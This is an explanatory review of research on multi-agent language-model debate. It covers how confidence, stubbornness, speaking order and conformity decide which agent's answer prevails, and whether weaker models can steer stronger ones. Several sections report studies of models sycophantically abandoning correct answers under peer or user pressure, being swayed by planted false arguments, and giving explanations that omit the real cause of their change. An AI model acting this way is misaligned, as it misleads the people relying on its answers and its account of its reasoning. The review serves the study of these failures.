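The model fitted well, with a mean squared error of about 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of 4 or 5 percentage points in a probability. But Bause and colleagues estimated new weights for each question, and with five agents the model has 25 adjustable numbers: five for stubbornness, five for α and fifteen for how much the agents influence one another. A close fit to the debates used to estimate these numbers is therefore weaker evidence than a correct prediction of new debates.

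The estimated weights varied considerably between questions, and one or a few agents usually had most of the influence. To find out what those agents had in common, Bause and colleagues calculated each agent's initial confidence from its probabilities. The score is 0 if the agent considers all options equally likely and 1 if it is certain of one. An agent that gives one of four options a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly scores about 0.69, whether or not the favoured option is right.

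The best predictor of an agent's influence was its confidence, especially its relative confidence (its confidence divided by that of the second most confident agent). So a moderately confident agent can lead a hesitant group but might have little influence among equally confident agents. Competence, measured as the probability an agent initially gave to the right answer, also helped predict influence, as did the agent's prompt and its agreement with the others.

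Together, these variables explained about 70% of the variation in influence. They also identified whether a given agent would be the most influential in its group with about 90% accuracy, but always guessing "no" would be right 80% of the time, because only one agent in five can be the most influential.

Bause and colleagues found that agents were more likely to keep their first answer when they were confident, whether or not the majority agreed with them, and that stubborn agents had the most influence. The formula for an agent's weight multiplies its initial belief by its stubbornness, so the link between stubbornness and influence is partly built in. The link between confidence and stubbornness is more informative because it isn't built in.

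The agents nearly always reached consensus, which seems at odds with all this. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) notes that the Friedkin–Johnsen model usually stops short of consensus if agents keep any weight on their initial opinions. In the two-agent example, the agents stop at 0.41 and 0.37. Bause and colleagues also found the consensus surprising. Perhaps only one agent was stubborn, in which case everyone would end at that agent's belief. This would also explain why so few agents had most of the influence.

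### How far this applies to unequal models

None of these groups combined models of different ability. The agents told to act as a careless student or a talentless rookie may have been less accurate, but a capable model playing such a role isn't the same as a weak model. The role prompts also changed how much influence agents had, which Bause and colleagues take as a sign that an agent's apparent confidence matters. But the same prompts told some agents that they always make mistakes, so the effect of seeming unsure is hard to separate from the effect of being wrong.

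The link between confidence and stubbornness may not hold in groups that mix different models. Agents running on Qwen2.5-14B were less confident than those running on the other models, but also less likely to switch to a majority they had initially disagreed with. So although the more confident of two copies of the same model may be more stubborn, a less confident model may be harder to sway than a different, more confident one. Prompts that make an agent less agreeable could weaken this link further.

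Some stubbornness may come from having written the answer oneself. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models and found that they were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it reduced the overconfidence. In a debate, each agent sees its earlier answer as its own and the others' answers as input, so this bias would make it more likely to keep its answer. If the bias were equally strong in every agent, all of them would be slower to change their answers, so it would help a weaker agent only if it were stronger in that agent than in the others.

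### When following confidence is costly

A group that follows its most confident member does well if that member is also the best informed. Bause and colleagues measure the extra error from following the wrong members, which they call routing regret. It is the agents' average Brier loss, weighted by their influence, minus the loss of the agent that is best on that question. The Brier loss is the sum of the squared gaps between each option's probability and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others).

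In the two-agent example with two options, the stronger agent's loss is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08 and the weaker agent's is 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. Weighting these by 0.17 and 0.83 gives an average loss of about 0.82, so the routing regret is about 0.74. With equal weights, the regret would be 0.45.

A group has two advantages over its best member that can offset some routing regret. Different agents may be best on different questions, so a group that follows the right one each time can beat the agent that is best overall. Averaging different beliefs also cancels out some of their errors. Bause and colleagues prove that the group does better than its best single agent, on average over all questions, when these two gains together exceed the routing regret. In the example, the group gains nothing from specialisation because the stronger agent is also the best on the question. Averaging reduces the loss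 by only 0.07, far less than the regret of 0.74.

They also calculate how often a group can follow the wrong agent before it would do better by averaging everyone's beliefs equally. Suppose there are three agents and four options, and on each question exactly one agent knows the answer and gives it a probability of 0.9. The other two guess, giving every option 0.25. Following the agent that knows gives a loss of about 0.01, and following a guesser gives 0.75. The equal average gives the right answer (0.9 + 0.25 + 0.25)/3, or about 0.47, for a loss of 0.38. Following one agent therefore beats averaging only if the group picks the wrong agent less than about 50% of the time. Picking at random would be wrong 67% of the time, so confidence has to identify the right agent more often than chance would, but it doesn't have to be very reliable.

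However, the Brier loss rewards confidence as well as correctness. If only the final answer counts, the equal average always picks the correct answer in this example, since 0.47 is the highest of the four probabilities. Any mistake about whom to follow would then make the group worse. The 50% figure applies to groups that need accurate probabilities, and groups that need only a correct choice should tolerate fewer such mistakes.

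The result changes if the two weaker agents share a misconception. Suppose each assigns a probability of only 0.1 to the right answer and 0.6 to the same wrong answer. The equal average then favours the wrong answer by 0.41 to 0.37, while following the most confident agent gives the right one, because the outnumbered agent that knows the answer is also the most confident. But if the two weaker agents assigned 0.95 to their wrong answer, they would be the most confident, and following confidence would fail as well.

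Much depends on whether confident agents tend to be right. In the groups Bause and colleagues studied, more confident copies of GPT-5.4 Mini gave the right answer a higher probability on MMLU-Pro. Discussion also raised accuracy on that benchmark, from 80–82% for the averaged initial beliefs to 82–84%, though it brought GPT-5.4 Mini no consistent gain on CommonsenseQA. Confident agents often have a reason for their confidence, and a group that gave every agent equal weight would lose that information.

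But the way Bause and colleagues measured competence weakens this reply. When all five agents favour the right answer, the most confident one gives it a high probability and so counts as highly competent. At 80% accuracy, many questions will be like this. They add to the correlation between confidence and competence without showing whom to trust when agents disagree. The link between competence and influence was also less pronounced than the link between stubbornness and influence.

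### Beliefs that leave the starting range

All of this assumes that a group's final belief is a mixture of its initial ones. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* tested that assumption on ten medical cases. Three copies of a model received a list of symptoms, ranked possible diseases from a list of 42, and gave each a probability. Over the next five rounds, each copy read one neighbour's previous answer and revised its own ranking. The experimenters ran each case three times with each of Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20b, for a total of 30 runs per model.

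In one run, the probability that Llama agents gave to the correct diagnosis, COVID, rose from 0.60 to 0.93. This was higher than any agent's initial probability, so no weighted average of the initial probabilities could produce it. At least one agent moved more than 0.10 outside the range of initial probabilities in 77% of Llama runs, 23% of Qwen runs and 27% of gpt-oss runs. With a threshold of 0.02, this happened in about three quarters of runs for each of the three models.

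The proposed explanation is that each agent moves towards its neighbour and also towards a hidden "anchor", a belief that may differ from the one it first stated. If the anchor equals the initial belief, this is the Friedkin–Johnsen model. The anchor model fit the data better than the Friedkin–Johnsen model for all three language models, as expected, because it has more adjustable parameters. The experimenters then tried to predict how beliefs would change in runs they had not used for fitting, scoring the predictions on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average change.

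| Model | DeGroot | Friedkin–Johnsen | Hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The hidden anchor was clearly useful only for Llama, and it made predictions much worse for gpt-oss. But the Friedkin–Johnsen model didn't predict new runs well for any of the three language models, which makes the close fit found by Bause and colleagues look less conclusive. The two results aren't directly comparable, because *Hidden Anchors* scored round-to-round changes and used a version of the Friedkin–Johnsen model with fewer adjustable parameters. However, only *Hidden Anchors* tested its predictions on unseen runs.

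The experimenters also inferred the anchor from the agents' answers rather than finding it inside the model. Some of the movement may have a simpler explanation. If two doctors independently think that a diagnosis is 60% likely, each can reasonably become more than 60% sure on learning that the other agrees. An average can't represent this, because averaging two equal estimates leaves them unchanged. Copies of one model have less reason to become more confident when they agree, since they are likely to share the same mistakes. Leaving the starting range also wasn't associated with better diagnoses. Llama, which did so most, finished with the right diagnosis in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for each of the others.

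In mixed groups, a weight calculated from initial beliefs may therefore overstate an agent's influence. Suppose a stronger agent drifts towards an answer it would have reached anyway, and a weaker agent happened to favour that answer from the start. Under the Friedkin–Johnsen model, that drift would count as the weaker agent's influence. A comparison group of identical copies, like the one Nilayam and colleagues use, would help distinguish such drift from actual influence.

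### Are weaker models more overconfident?

If weaker models were less sure of themselves, following the more confident agent would mostly mean following the stronger one, but the evidence on models' stated confidence is not encouraging. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, asked eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions and state their confidence from 0 to 100. The questions came from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. The table shows seven of the models. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers given with similar confidence.

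| Model | ARC accuracy | ARC calibration error | TruthfulQA accuracy | TruthfulQA calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.7% | 0.50 | 22.4% | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.0% | 0.23 | 59.0% | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.8% | 0.02 | 78.5% | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.4% | 0.55 | 24.8% | 0.54 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.8% | 0.16 | 50.7% | 0.40 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 25.5% | 0.69 | 23.7% | 0.68 |
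| Gemma-3-12B | 89.2% | 0.07 | 67.1% | 0.26 |

The median stated confidence was between 80 and 100 for every model on both sets of questions. Larger models were better calibrated because they were more accurate, while their stated confidence hardly differed from that of smaller models. If a group weighted answers by stated confidence, a model that is right 25% of the time would therefore have nearly as much influence as one that is right 90% of the time.

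More recent models show a similar pattern in longer jobs. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to estimate, before starting, their chance of completing command-line tasks. On one set of tasks, GLM-5.2, the larger model, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On a harder set, the figures were 15, 24 and 41. The large gap between the two 9-billion-parameter models suggests that training matters as well as size.

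Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, and found an average confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people tend to be. Most models found two of the question sets easy and were underconfident about them, but Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest model, was the exception. In a mixed group, the same question can be hard for a weaker agent and easy for a stronger one, so the weaker agent may be too sure of a wrong answer while the stronger agent is not sure enough of the right one.

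Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in confidence. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached, and to state the probability that the guess would be within a given number of years. Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 53.0% and 53.8%, but Haiku's average confidence was 79.8% and Gemini's was 53.4%. A group that followed the more confident model would side with Haiku, although it was slightly less accurate. Across the study, models trained to reason at length were better calibrated on this task than ordinary chat models, with an average calibration error of 0.04 compared with 0.15.

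Smaller models are usually more overconfident, but not always. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (2025) found that models with 7 and 13 billion parameters stated far too much confidence, while the 70-billion-parameter model in the same family did not. But when it measured confidence from answer probabilities, the smaller models were better calibrated on one task and worse on another. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), models judged how certain climate scientists were about various statements. Llama-3-70B strongly overestimated the scientists' certainty, while Llama-3-8B's estimates were fairly accurate. However, how well a model judges other people's confidence may have little to do with its confidence in its own answers.

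*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, 2026) provides a stronger objection. It tests whether a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, whatever its general level of confidence. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 50% is no better than guessing. GPT-4.1 was nearly twice as accurate as Ministral-3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters. Yet on this measure, with the best method for each model, Ministral scored 72% on MMLU and 74% on medical exam questions, compared with 62% and 67% for GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 scored higher on TruthfulQA, by 71% to 62%.

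This seems to conflict with Shen, who found scores near 50% for models below 2 billion parameters and at best 66% for the larger ones. The results probably differ partly because Kapikiran and colleagues used the probabilities that a model assigns when judging its answer, while Shen used the confidence it states as a number. A small model may contain useful information about its own reliability that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

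Even so, knowing which of its own answers are doubtful isn't enough for an agent debating in a mixed group. Its confidence must also be comparable with that of the other agents. Suppose a weaker agent is 95% confident when right and 85% when wrong, while a stronger agent is 80% confident when right and 60% when wrong. Each is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, but the weaker agent is more confident than the stronger one on every question.

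### Putting confidence on a common scale

One remedy is to adjust each agent's stated confidence to match its past accuracy. Shen did this using 200 questions with known answers for each task, and reduced the calibration error of Qwen2.5-0.5B on the science questions from 0.50 to 0.02. Shen proved that the adjustment can't improve a model's ranking of its own answers, but it does stop an inaccurate model from reporting as much confidence as an accurate one. It has to be fitted separately for each task because the same model may need a much larger correction on one kind of question than on another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a debate system called ReConcile that adjusts the stated confidence of different models and weights their votes by the result.

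Debate itself may make confidence a less reliable sign of who is right. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Ministral agents reported 98% confidence on average after debating hard mathematics problems on which they were right 14% of the time. On difficult MMLU questions, Qwen agents were 4.2 points more confident in right answers than in wrong ones when they checked their work alone, but only 1.4 points more confident when they debated. In over half of the Qwen and Ministral teams, all members reported exactly the same confidence, so weighting their votes by confidence would change nothing.

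*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) therefore builds calibration into the debate. It trains agents to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10, rewarding ratings that match how often they are right, and then trains them to use one another's ratings when revising their answers. The second step matters because calibrating the ratings alone changes only how much each answer counts in a vote. It doesn't make an overconfident agent more willing to change its mind or a flexible agent less willing.

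## When an agent changes its answer, has it been persuaded?

An agent that changes its answer often hasn't been persuaded. Language models frequently change an answer when a prompt only asks them to think again, so the share of answers that change during a debate overstates how much the agents influence one another. In a mixed group, this can make a weaker agent look persuasive when its partner would have changed its answer anyway.

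### How many answers change with no peers present

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured this unsteadiness in five copies of GPT-4o in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. The copies answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions separately, and the experimenters followed up 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. This gave 5,200 cases, each one agent's answer to one question.

Each agent then answered the same question again in three separate calls. In one call it saw only its previous answer and an instruction to reconsider. In another it also saw the other four agents' answers, and in the third it saw their reasoning as well. All three calls started from the same first answer, so the experimenters could compare each agent's responses with and without input from its peers.

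With no peers, the agents changed 37.0% of their answers. Seeing the others' answers raised this to 46.9%, and seeing their reasoning raised it to 50.6%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rates were 39.2%, 46.5% and 51.1%. The agents changed nearly three quarters as many answers with no peers as in the full debate, so the full-debate rate alone would overstate how much they influenced each other.

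Hao and colleagues sorted the MMLU-Pro cases by what the agent did in all three calls.

| What the agent did | Cases | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer with no peers | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Held it alone, but took a peer's answer on seeing the answers | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Held it in both those calls, but took a peer's answer on seeing the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |
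| Never changed | 1,687 | | | |
| Other patterns | 143 | | | |

The paper calls the 960 cases strict conformity because the agent was stable alone and followed its peers without knowing their reasons. These cases make up 29.3% of the 3,277 in which the agent was stable alone. On GPQA-Diamond, the strict conformity rate was 29.2%.

The 487 cases, only 9% of the total, come closest to persuasion because the reasoning had an effect and the bare answers had none. The reasoning also led agents from right to wrong slightly more often than from wrong to right. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was 77.35% accurate whether the agents had read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone.

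Even the 29% probably includes some unsteadiness, because the no-peer check tested each agent only once. Suppose an agent changes its answer 40% of the time whatever it reads. It will pass the check 60% of the time, and in 40% of those cases it will then change its answer when it sees its peers' answers. If the new answer happens to match a peer's, the change counts as conformity even though the peers didn't cause it.

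The study's counts allow a more cautious estimate. In 1,094 cases, an agent changed its answer when it could see its peers' answers but not when it reconsidered alone. In 581 cases, the reverse happened. If the peers had no effect, these numbers should be about equal. The excess of 513 cases is 9.9% of the total. This estimate may be too low, since seeing peers' answers can also keep an agent from changing its own. Qwen3-Plus, for example, changed 74.1% of its MMLU-Pro answers when reconsidering alone but only 47.8% when it saw its peers' answers.

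How often a model changes its answer without being influenced by others depends on the model, the questions and the prompt, so no single figure can be subtracted from every experiment. The 37% comes from questions on which copies of one model disagreed, where a model is likely to waver. When Hao and colleagues used all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, GPT-4o changed 16.7% of its answers when told to reconsider and 8.8% when told to answer again. Working alone, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed only 11.9% of its answers, even on MMLU-Pro questions on which its copies had disagreed.

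### Returning to a usual answer, or checking it

Some changes in an agent's answer depend on what it would normally say. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied how eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google responded to user disagreement. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's disagreement, keeping everything else identical. Although the pressure came from a user rather than another agent, the method applies equally well to debate between agents.

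The experimenters asked each model 21 times for its verdict on short moral stories. They then replayed some conversations using a verdict the model had given in only a minority of those attempts. Nine of the ten models in this comparison returned to their usual verdict 33 to 77 percentage points more often after a fairly confident objection than after no objection. The content of the user's line made little difference.

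The same thing could happen in a debate. Suppose a stronger agent answers 10 in nine out of ten attempts but happens to open with 8. If a weaker agent answers 10 and the stronger one then switches to 10, the weaker agent gets credit for a change that almost any remark might have caused.

Disagreement also has far more effect on close decisions. When a model's own 21 verdicts were fairly evenly divided, an opposing opinion moved it about 40 points more than when they were unanimous. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar pattern with groups, where models readily adopted an answer that resembled their own but hardly ever one far from it.

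An agent can also change its answer because the disagreement prompted it to redo the work. Huang and Zhang gave six of the models arithmetic problems that required tracking two counters through repeated steps. When nobody objected, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out new calculations in 15% of replies. Under four of the six civil objections, it did so in 70% to 91% of replies, and most of those replies reached the right answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually changed its answer without showing any work, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned right answers more readily than wrong ones.

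Both models would have a high flip rate, but only one would have used the objection to check its answer. A weaker agent can therefore help a stronger one like Sonnet by disagreeing, even if its argument is worthless.

### Wrong answers that nobody gave

An agent that changes its answer because of what it reads may be responding to the text rather than to the peer who supposedly wrote it. Hu and Qu (2026) tested this in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, using six models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters and seven sets of questions. Each model answered a question, read a block of text containing the wrong answer it had found most plausible, and answered again.

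In the no-speaker version, the block repeated "The answer is B" six times without attributing it to anyone. Other versions attributed each line to a person or an expert. The table shows how often agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

| Inserted text | Right answers that turned wrong |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% |
| An option that did not exist | 15.2% |
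| A wrong answer with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same answer from numbered people | 57.4% |
| The same answer from named people, in conversational wording | 66.8% |
| The same answer from a panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

Attributing the answer to experts added 13 points, while attributing it to ordinary people added nothing. The effect also didn't depend on exact repetition, since six differently worded assertions changed 65.9% of correct answers.

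In a smaller test with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, Hu and Qu varied the number of lines. A single wrong assertion overturned 91.6% of correct answers when it had no speaker and 51.3% when it came from one named speaker. Six lines overturned 74.7% when they repeated one assertion and 62.7% when they came from six different speakers. Repeated text can therefore have as much effect as several agents who agree, even though it contains no independent evidence.

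If a stronger agent drops a right answer because a weaker agent's wrong one appears in its prompt, the weaker agent has still steered it, whether or not it matters who wrote the text. The no-speaker test helps explain such a change. Most of the effect remains without a named speaker, which suggests that hiding the agents' names would do little to protect small models like these.

The models were also very confident in their new wrong answers, giving them an average probability of 0.92, up from 0.06 before the text was inserted. A debate that weights answers by confidence would therefore give a corrupted agent almost full weight. Asking the agent why it changed its answer wouldn't help much. When text with no speaker caused the change, 95% of the models' explanations gave reasons about the subject of the question instead of mentioning the text.

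Larger experiments with peers confirm that when a model changes its answer, the content of the message often determines the new one. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 models. One peer with a wrong answer overturned 11.2% of right answers on MMLU. When four peers agreed on a wrong answer, models that abandoned their own answer switched to the peers' answer 83.6% of the time. MMLU questions have three wrong options, so random changes would have matched the peers only about a third of the time.

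Hussain and Nielbo also found that claiming to be certain made a peer less persuasive than just stating an answer, in at least 21 of the 23 models. Giving a one-line reason made the peer slightly more persuasive. So the advantage that Bause and colleagues found for confident agents may come mostly from keeping their own answers rather than from persuading others.

The quality of the reason can matter too. Hao and colleagues showed three models a peer's wrong answer in 500 cases, selected because GPT-4o seemed susceptible to the wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted it 64% of the time when it was shown alone, 78% when it came with empty general remarks, and 87% when it came with a plausible false argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the rates were 20%, 12% and 37%. The false arguments were also longer, so their content may not explain the whole difference. By contrast, elaborate false derivations showed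 no consistent advantage in the experiment by Nilayam and colleagues.

### Do larger models change their answers less?

Most experiments compare models by size, which is only a rough guide to strength, and their results conflict on whether smaller models are quicker to change their answers. If weaker agents were always quicker to change, stronger ones would nearly always prevail.

*LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (Song, Pala and colleagues, 2025) introduced KAIROS, a test that simulates a quiz with other contestants. The experimenters first record a model's own answer to each question and the likelihood it assigns to the alternatives. They then write the other contestants' answers to agree with the model or oppose it, sometimes with the wrong option it rated most likely. They also give the model a made-up history in which the contestants agreed with it anywhere from never to always.

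Larger models kept more of their right answers. *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), a later version of the study, also concludes that larger models are more resilient. However, Song and colleagues compared the answers given under pressure with the original answers, rather than with a second attempt without contestants. Some of the smaller models' extra changes might therefore have occurred even without contestants.

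In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had models write arguments for wrong options, then showed these arguments to seven models that had answered correctly. Within a family, larger models again changed their answers less, although Hu and Qu found the opposite among three sizes of Qwen2.5. The table compares the smallest and largest models in each family.

| Study and source of pressure | Smaller model: right answers lost | Larger model: right answers lost |
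|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues, quiz contestants | Qwen2.5-3B: 33% | Qwen2.5-14B: 26% |
| Song and colleagues, quiz contestants | Llama-3.2-3B: 36% | Llama-3.1-8B: 32% |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues, false arguments | Qwen3.5-4B: 64% | Qwen3.5-35B: 18% |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues, false arguments | Llama-3.1-8B: 97% | Llama-3.3-70B: 76% |
| Hu and Qu, text with no speaker | Qwen2.5-1.5B: 62% | Qwen2.5-7B: 92% |

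Hu and Qu took each answer directly from the model's probabilities, so the model could not reason before answering. Larger models may resist a false claim mainly by working through the question. When they can't, their greater sensitivity to patterns in a prompt may make them easier to sway. Minegishi and colleagues suspected a similar sensitivity in the naming game. But nobody has tested this explanation by running both kinds of experiment on the same models.

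Other results on model size are also mixed. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) found that Qwen models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters each changed about 32% of their answers under peer pressure. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) describes one earlier study in which larger models agreed with users more and another in which larger models were more independent of their peers.

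Comparisons between families are even less reliable. Llama-3.3-70B lost 76% of its right answers to false arguments, while Qwen3.5-9B, about an eighth of its size, lost 39%. In an analysis of arguments that models wrote for one another, which model was challenged accounted for 77% of the variation in flip rates, and which model wrote the argument for only 12%.

The models that were hardest to sway also wrote the most effective false arguments. GPT-5.1, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-35B each overturned at least 57% of the other models' correct answers, compared with 24% for Llama-3.1-8B. Part of this gap arises because each model's average excludes its effect on itself, so Llama-3.1-8B's average excludes the easiest target. If every model argued equally well, the figures would still be about 54% and 40%. The rest of the gap suggests that models that are harder to sway also tend to be more persuasive,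 which usually favours the stronger agent.

### How unequal flip rates create influence

An agent can prevail without being persuasive if its partner changes answers more often than it does. Suppose two agents disagree on 100 questions. On 25 of them, the first agent adopts the second's answer while the second keeps its own. On 5, the reverse happens. The second agent therefore prevails five times as often as the first, regardless of which agent is right.

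If the first agent is the stronger one, this can lower its accuracy. Suppose it is right on 70 of the 100 questions, the weaker agent is right on the other 30, and each is as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. On average, the stronger agent loses 17.5 right answers and gains 7.5, so its score falls from 70 to 60, while the weaker agent's rises from 30 to 32.

A stronger agent can switch to a weaker agent's answer without being given a better argument, and with only two options it can do so without any argument. If the two disagree and the stronger agent is unsteady, any change it makes will be to its partner's answer. A measure that counts whose answer wins, like the one Xu and colleagues use, would then credit the weaker agent with influence even if the stronger one had never read its messages. Questions with more options reduce this problem, because a random change is less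 likely to match the partner's answer.

But an agent that is unsteady when reconsidering alone isn't always easy for others to sway. Hao and colleagues took questions that both GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had answered correctly and showed each model the same four peers, three of whom supported a wrong answer. GPT-4o gave up 5.1% of its correct answers and Qwen3-Plus 2.9%, even though Qwen3-Plus had been much less steady alone. The two tests used different questions, however, and most of those in the peer test were probably easier than the ones that had divided copies of Qwen3-Plus.

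Which of two agents looks more pliable in a debate can also depend on the kind of disagreement. In Huang and Zhang's moral stories, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often when a user stated the opposite opinion, but only 5 points more often when the user tentatively questioned its verdict without offering another. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 and 22 points.

Past agreement also affects whether an agent changes its answer. In KAIROS, Qwen2.5-14B kept 67.5% of its right answers when contestants who had never agreed with it supported its most plausible wrong option, but only 54.0% when the contestants had always agreed with it. A weaker agent that agrees with a stronger one on easy questions could therefore gain influence over it on hard ones, where the weaker agent is more likely to be wrong.

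### What would show that a weaker agent steered a stronger one

Suppose A, the stronger agent in the party venues example, switches from 10 to B's answer of 8. Before crediting B with the change, an experimenter should ask A the question alone many times to see whether 10 was its usual answer or a lucky exception. Asking each agent every question this way also confirms which one is stronger on them.

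The experimenter should then repeat A's second call many times, with and without B's message. Both versions should include the same previous answer, the same instruction and about the same amount of text. If A changes its answer to 8 in 3 of 20 attempts without the message and in 11 of 20 with it, the message raised the rate by 40 percentage points. For a longer debate, the comparison should run for the same number of rounds.

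Claims about why A changed its answer require further comparisons. If B's reasoning matters, B's full message should have more effect than the answer 8 alone. If A is deferring to B as a peer, the message should have more effect than the same text attributed to no one. To show that B's weakness matters, the experimenter would also have to test a copy of A that defends 8. If the copy changes A's answer just as often, the risk comes from any agent that is wrong, and weaker agents add to it mainly by being wrong more often.

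A study also has to make the same measurements of A's influence on B, and include the questions on which B is right. Otherwise it could report every case in which A adopted B's wrong answer and miss a larger number in which B adopted A's answer or corrected A's mistake. Whether the group's answer changed is a separate question, because A can change its answer without changing the result of the vote.

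None of these experiments includes every comparison. Hao and colleagues include the no-peer control, but their debates involve copies of one model. Song and colleagues wrote the opposing answers themselves, as did Hu and Qu. Nilayam and colleagues come closest because they include comparison groups of identical copies, but their corruption rates don't show whether an agent moved to its partner's answer. Comparing each new answer with the weaker agent's opening answer would show this without any new debates.

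## Does it help an agent to speak first, at length or less agreeably?

An agent wins more disagreements if it speaks first or concedes less readily, whether it is the stronger or the weaker agent. Longer arguments sometimes help too, but the effect is small on many questions, and few experiments separate the length of an argument from its content.

### Speaking first

The best evidence on speaking order comes from Xu and colleagues, who tested groups made up of two copies of a weaker model and one copy of a stronger one. The stronger model was either Gemini 2.5 Flash or Gemini 3 Flash, and each was paired with the same five weaker models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 4 Scout, making ten pairings. Each group answered 798 multiple-choice questions: 200 each from MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines) and AQuA-RAT (algebra problems), and all 198 from GPQA-Diamond.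 The agents debated each question in turn for four rounds, once with the stronger agent speaking first and once with it speaking last.

When the stronger agent spoke first, its answer won 79.8% of the disagreements that ended with one side's initial answer. When it spoke last, its share fell to 58.8%, which is still high for an agent outnumbered two to one, and the weaker pair won about 41%. The agents would have changed some answers whatever they read, but that can't easily explain the 21-point difference, because the models and questions were the same in both orders.

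In three of the ten pairings, though, the weaker pair won most disagreements when it spoke first. All three had Gemini 2.5 Flash as the stronger agent. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite won 64% of disagreements against it, two copies of Ministral 14B won 57%, and two copies of Mistral Small won 53%. Gemini 2.5 Flash was only 8 to 12 points more accurate than these models when each worked alone. Xu and colleagues estimate that speaking last reduces the stronger agent's influence by 21 points at the average capability gap, which was also 21 points, and that this loss shrinks by 0.39 points for each additional point of gap. The estimated loss is therefore about 25 points when the gap is 10 points and about 14 when it is 40.

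The effect of speaking order also depended on the type of question. The stronger agent won 75% to 82% of disagreements on all four collections when it spoke first. When it spoke last, it won 73% on algebra, 63% on MMLU-Pro, 54% on GPQA-Diamond and 45% on SuperGPQA. Algebra is probably the easiest of these to check, which fits the earlier contrast between mathematics and questions where a right answer is hard to recognise.

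One SuperGPQA question asks what determines the dimensions of a machine key, a small piece of metal that locks a wheel to a shaft. Working alone, Gemini 2.5 Flash gives the right answer, the diameter of the shaft. When it speaks third, after two copies of Flash-Lite have chosen the thickness of the key, it chooses thickness too. No agent mentions the shaft's diameter during the discussion, and all three keep the wrong answer to the end.

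In this example the stronger agent spoke late, but it had also just read two messages that agreed with each other. Xu and colleagues tested only two orders, so their results don't separate the effect of speaking late from the effect of facing two agents that agree. Testing the stronger agent in the middle position, or against a single weaker agent, would help. In Wynn and colleagues' version of debate, all the agents answer before reading anything, so the discussion at least includes the stronger agent's own answer.

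*Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) seems to contradict this, because it found that debate works better when the correct viewpoint comes last. According to Xu and colleagues, however, the agents in that study had already formed their viewpoints independently, and the study varied only the order in which each agent read them before revising. In turn-by-turn debate, a late speaker may already have changed its answer because of what it has read. Both results could therefore be true. An agent might have the most influence if it settled on an answer before reading the others' and they then read its answer last, but neither study tested this combination.

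Since nobody knows in advance which viewpoint is correct, *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* proposes letting the agent whose answers have been most consistent across rounds speak last. But this would also favor an agent that keeps giving the same wrong answer.

The advantage of speaking first may also fade. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democratic and a neutral agent in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. Early on, all the agents' attitudes leaned towards whichever partisan agent had spoken first, but by the closing remarks the order made little difference. However, these agents were playing political roles and had no question to settle, whereas the groups of Xu and colleagues had to choose one answer and nearly always produced a majority.

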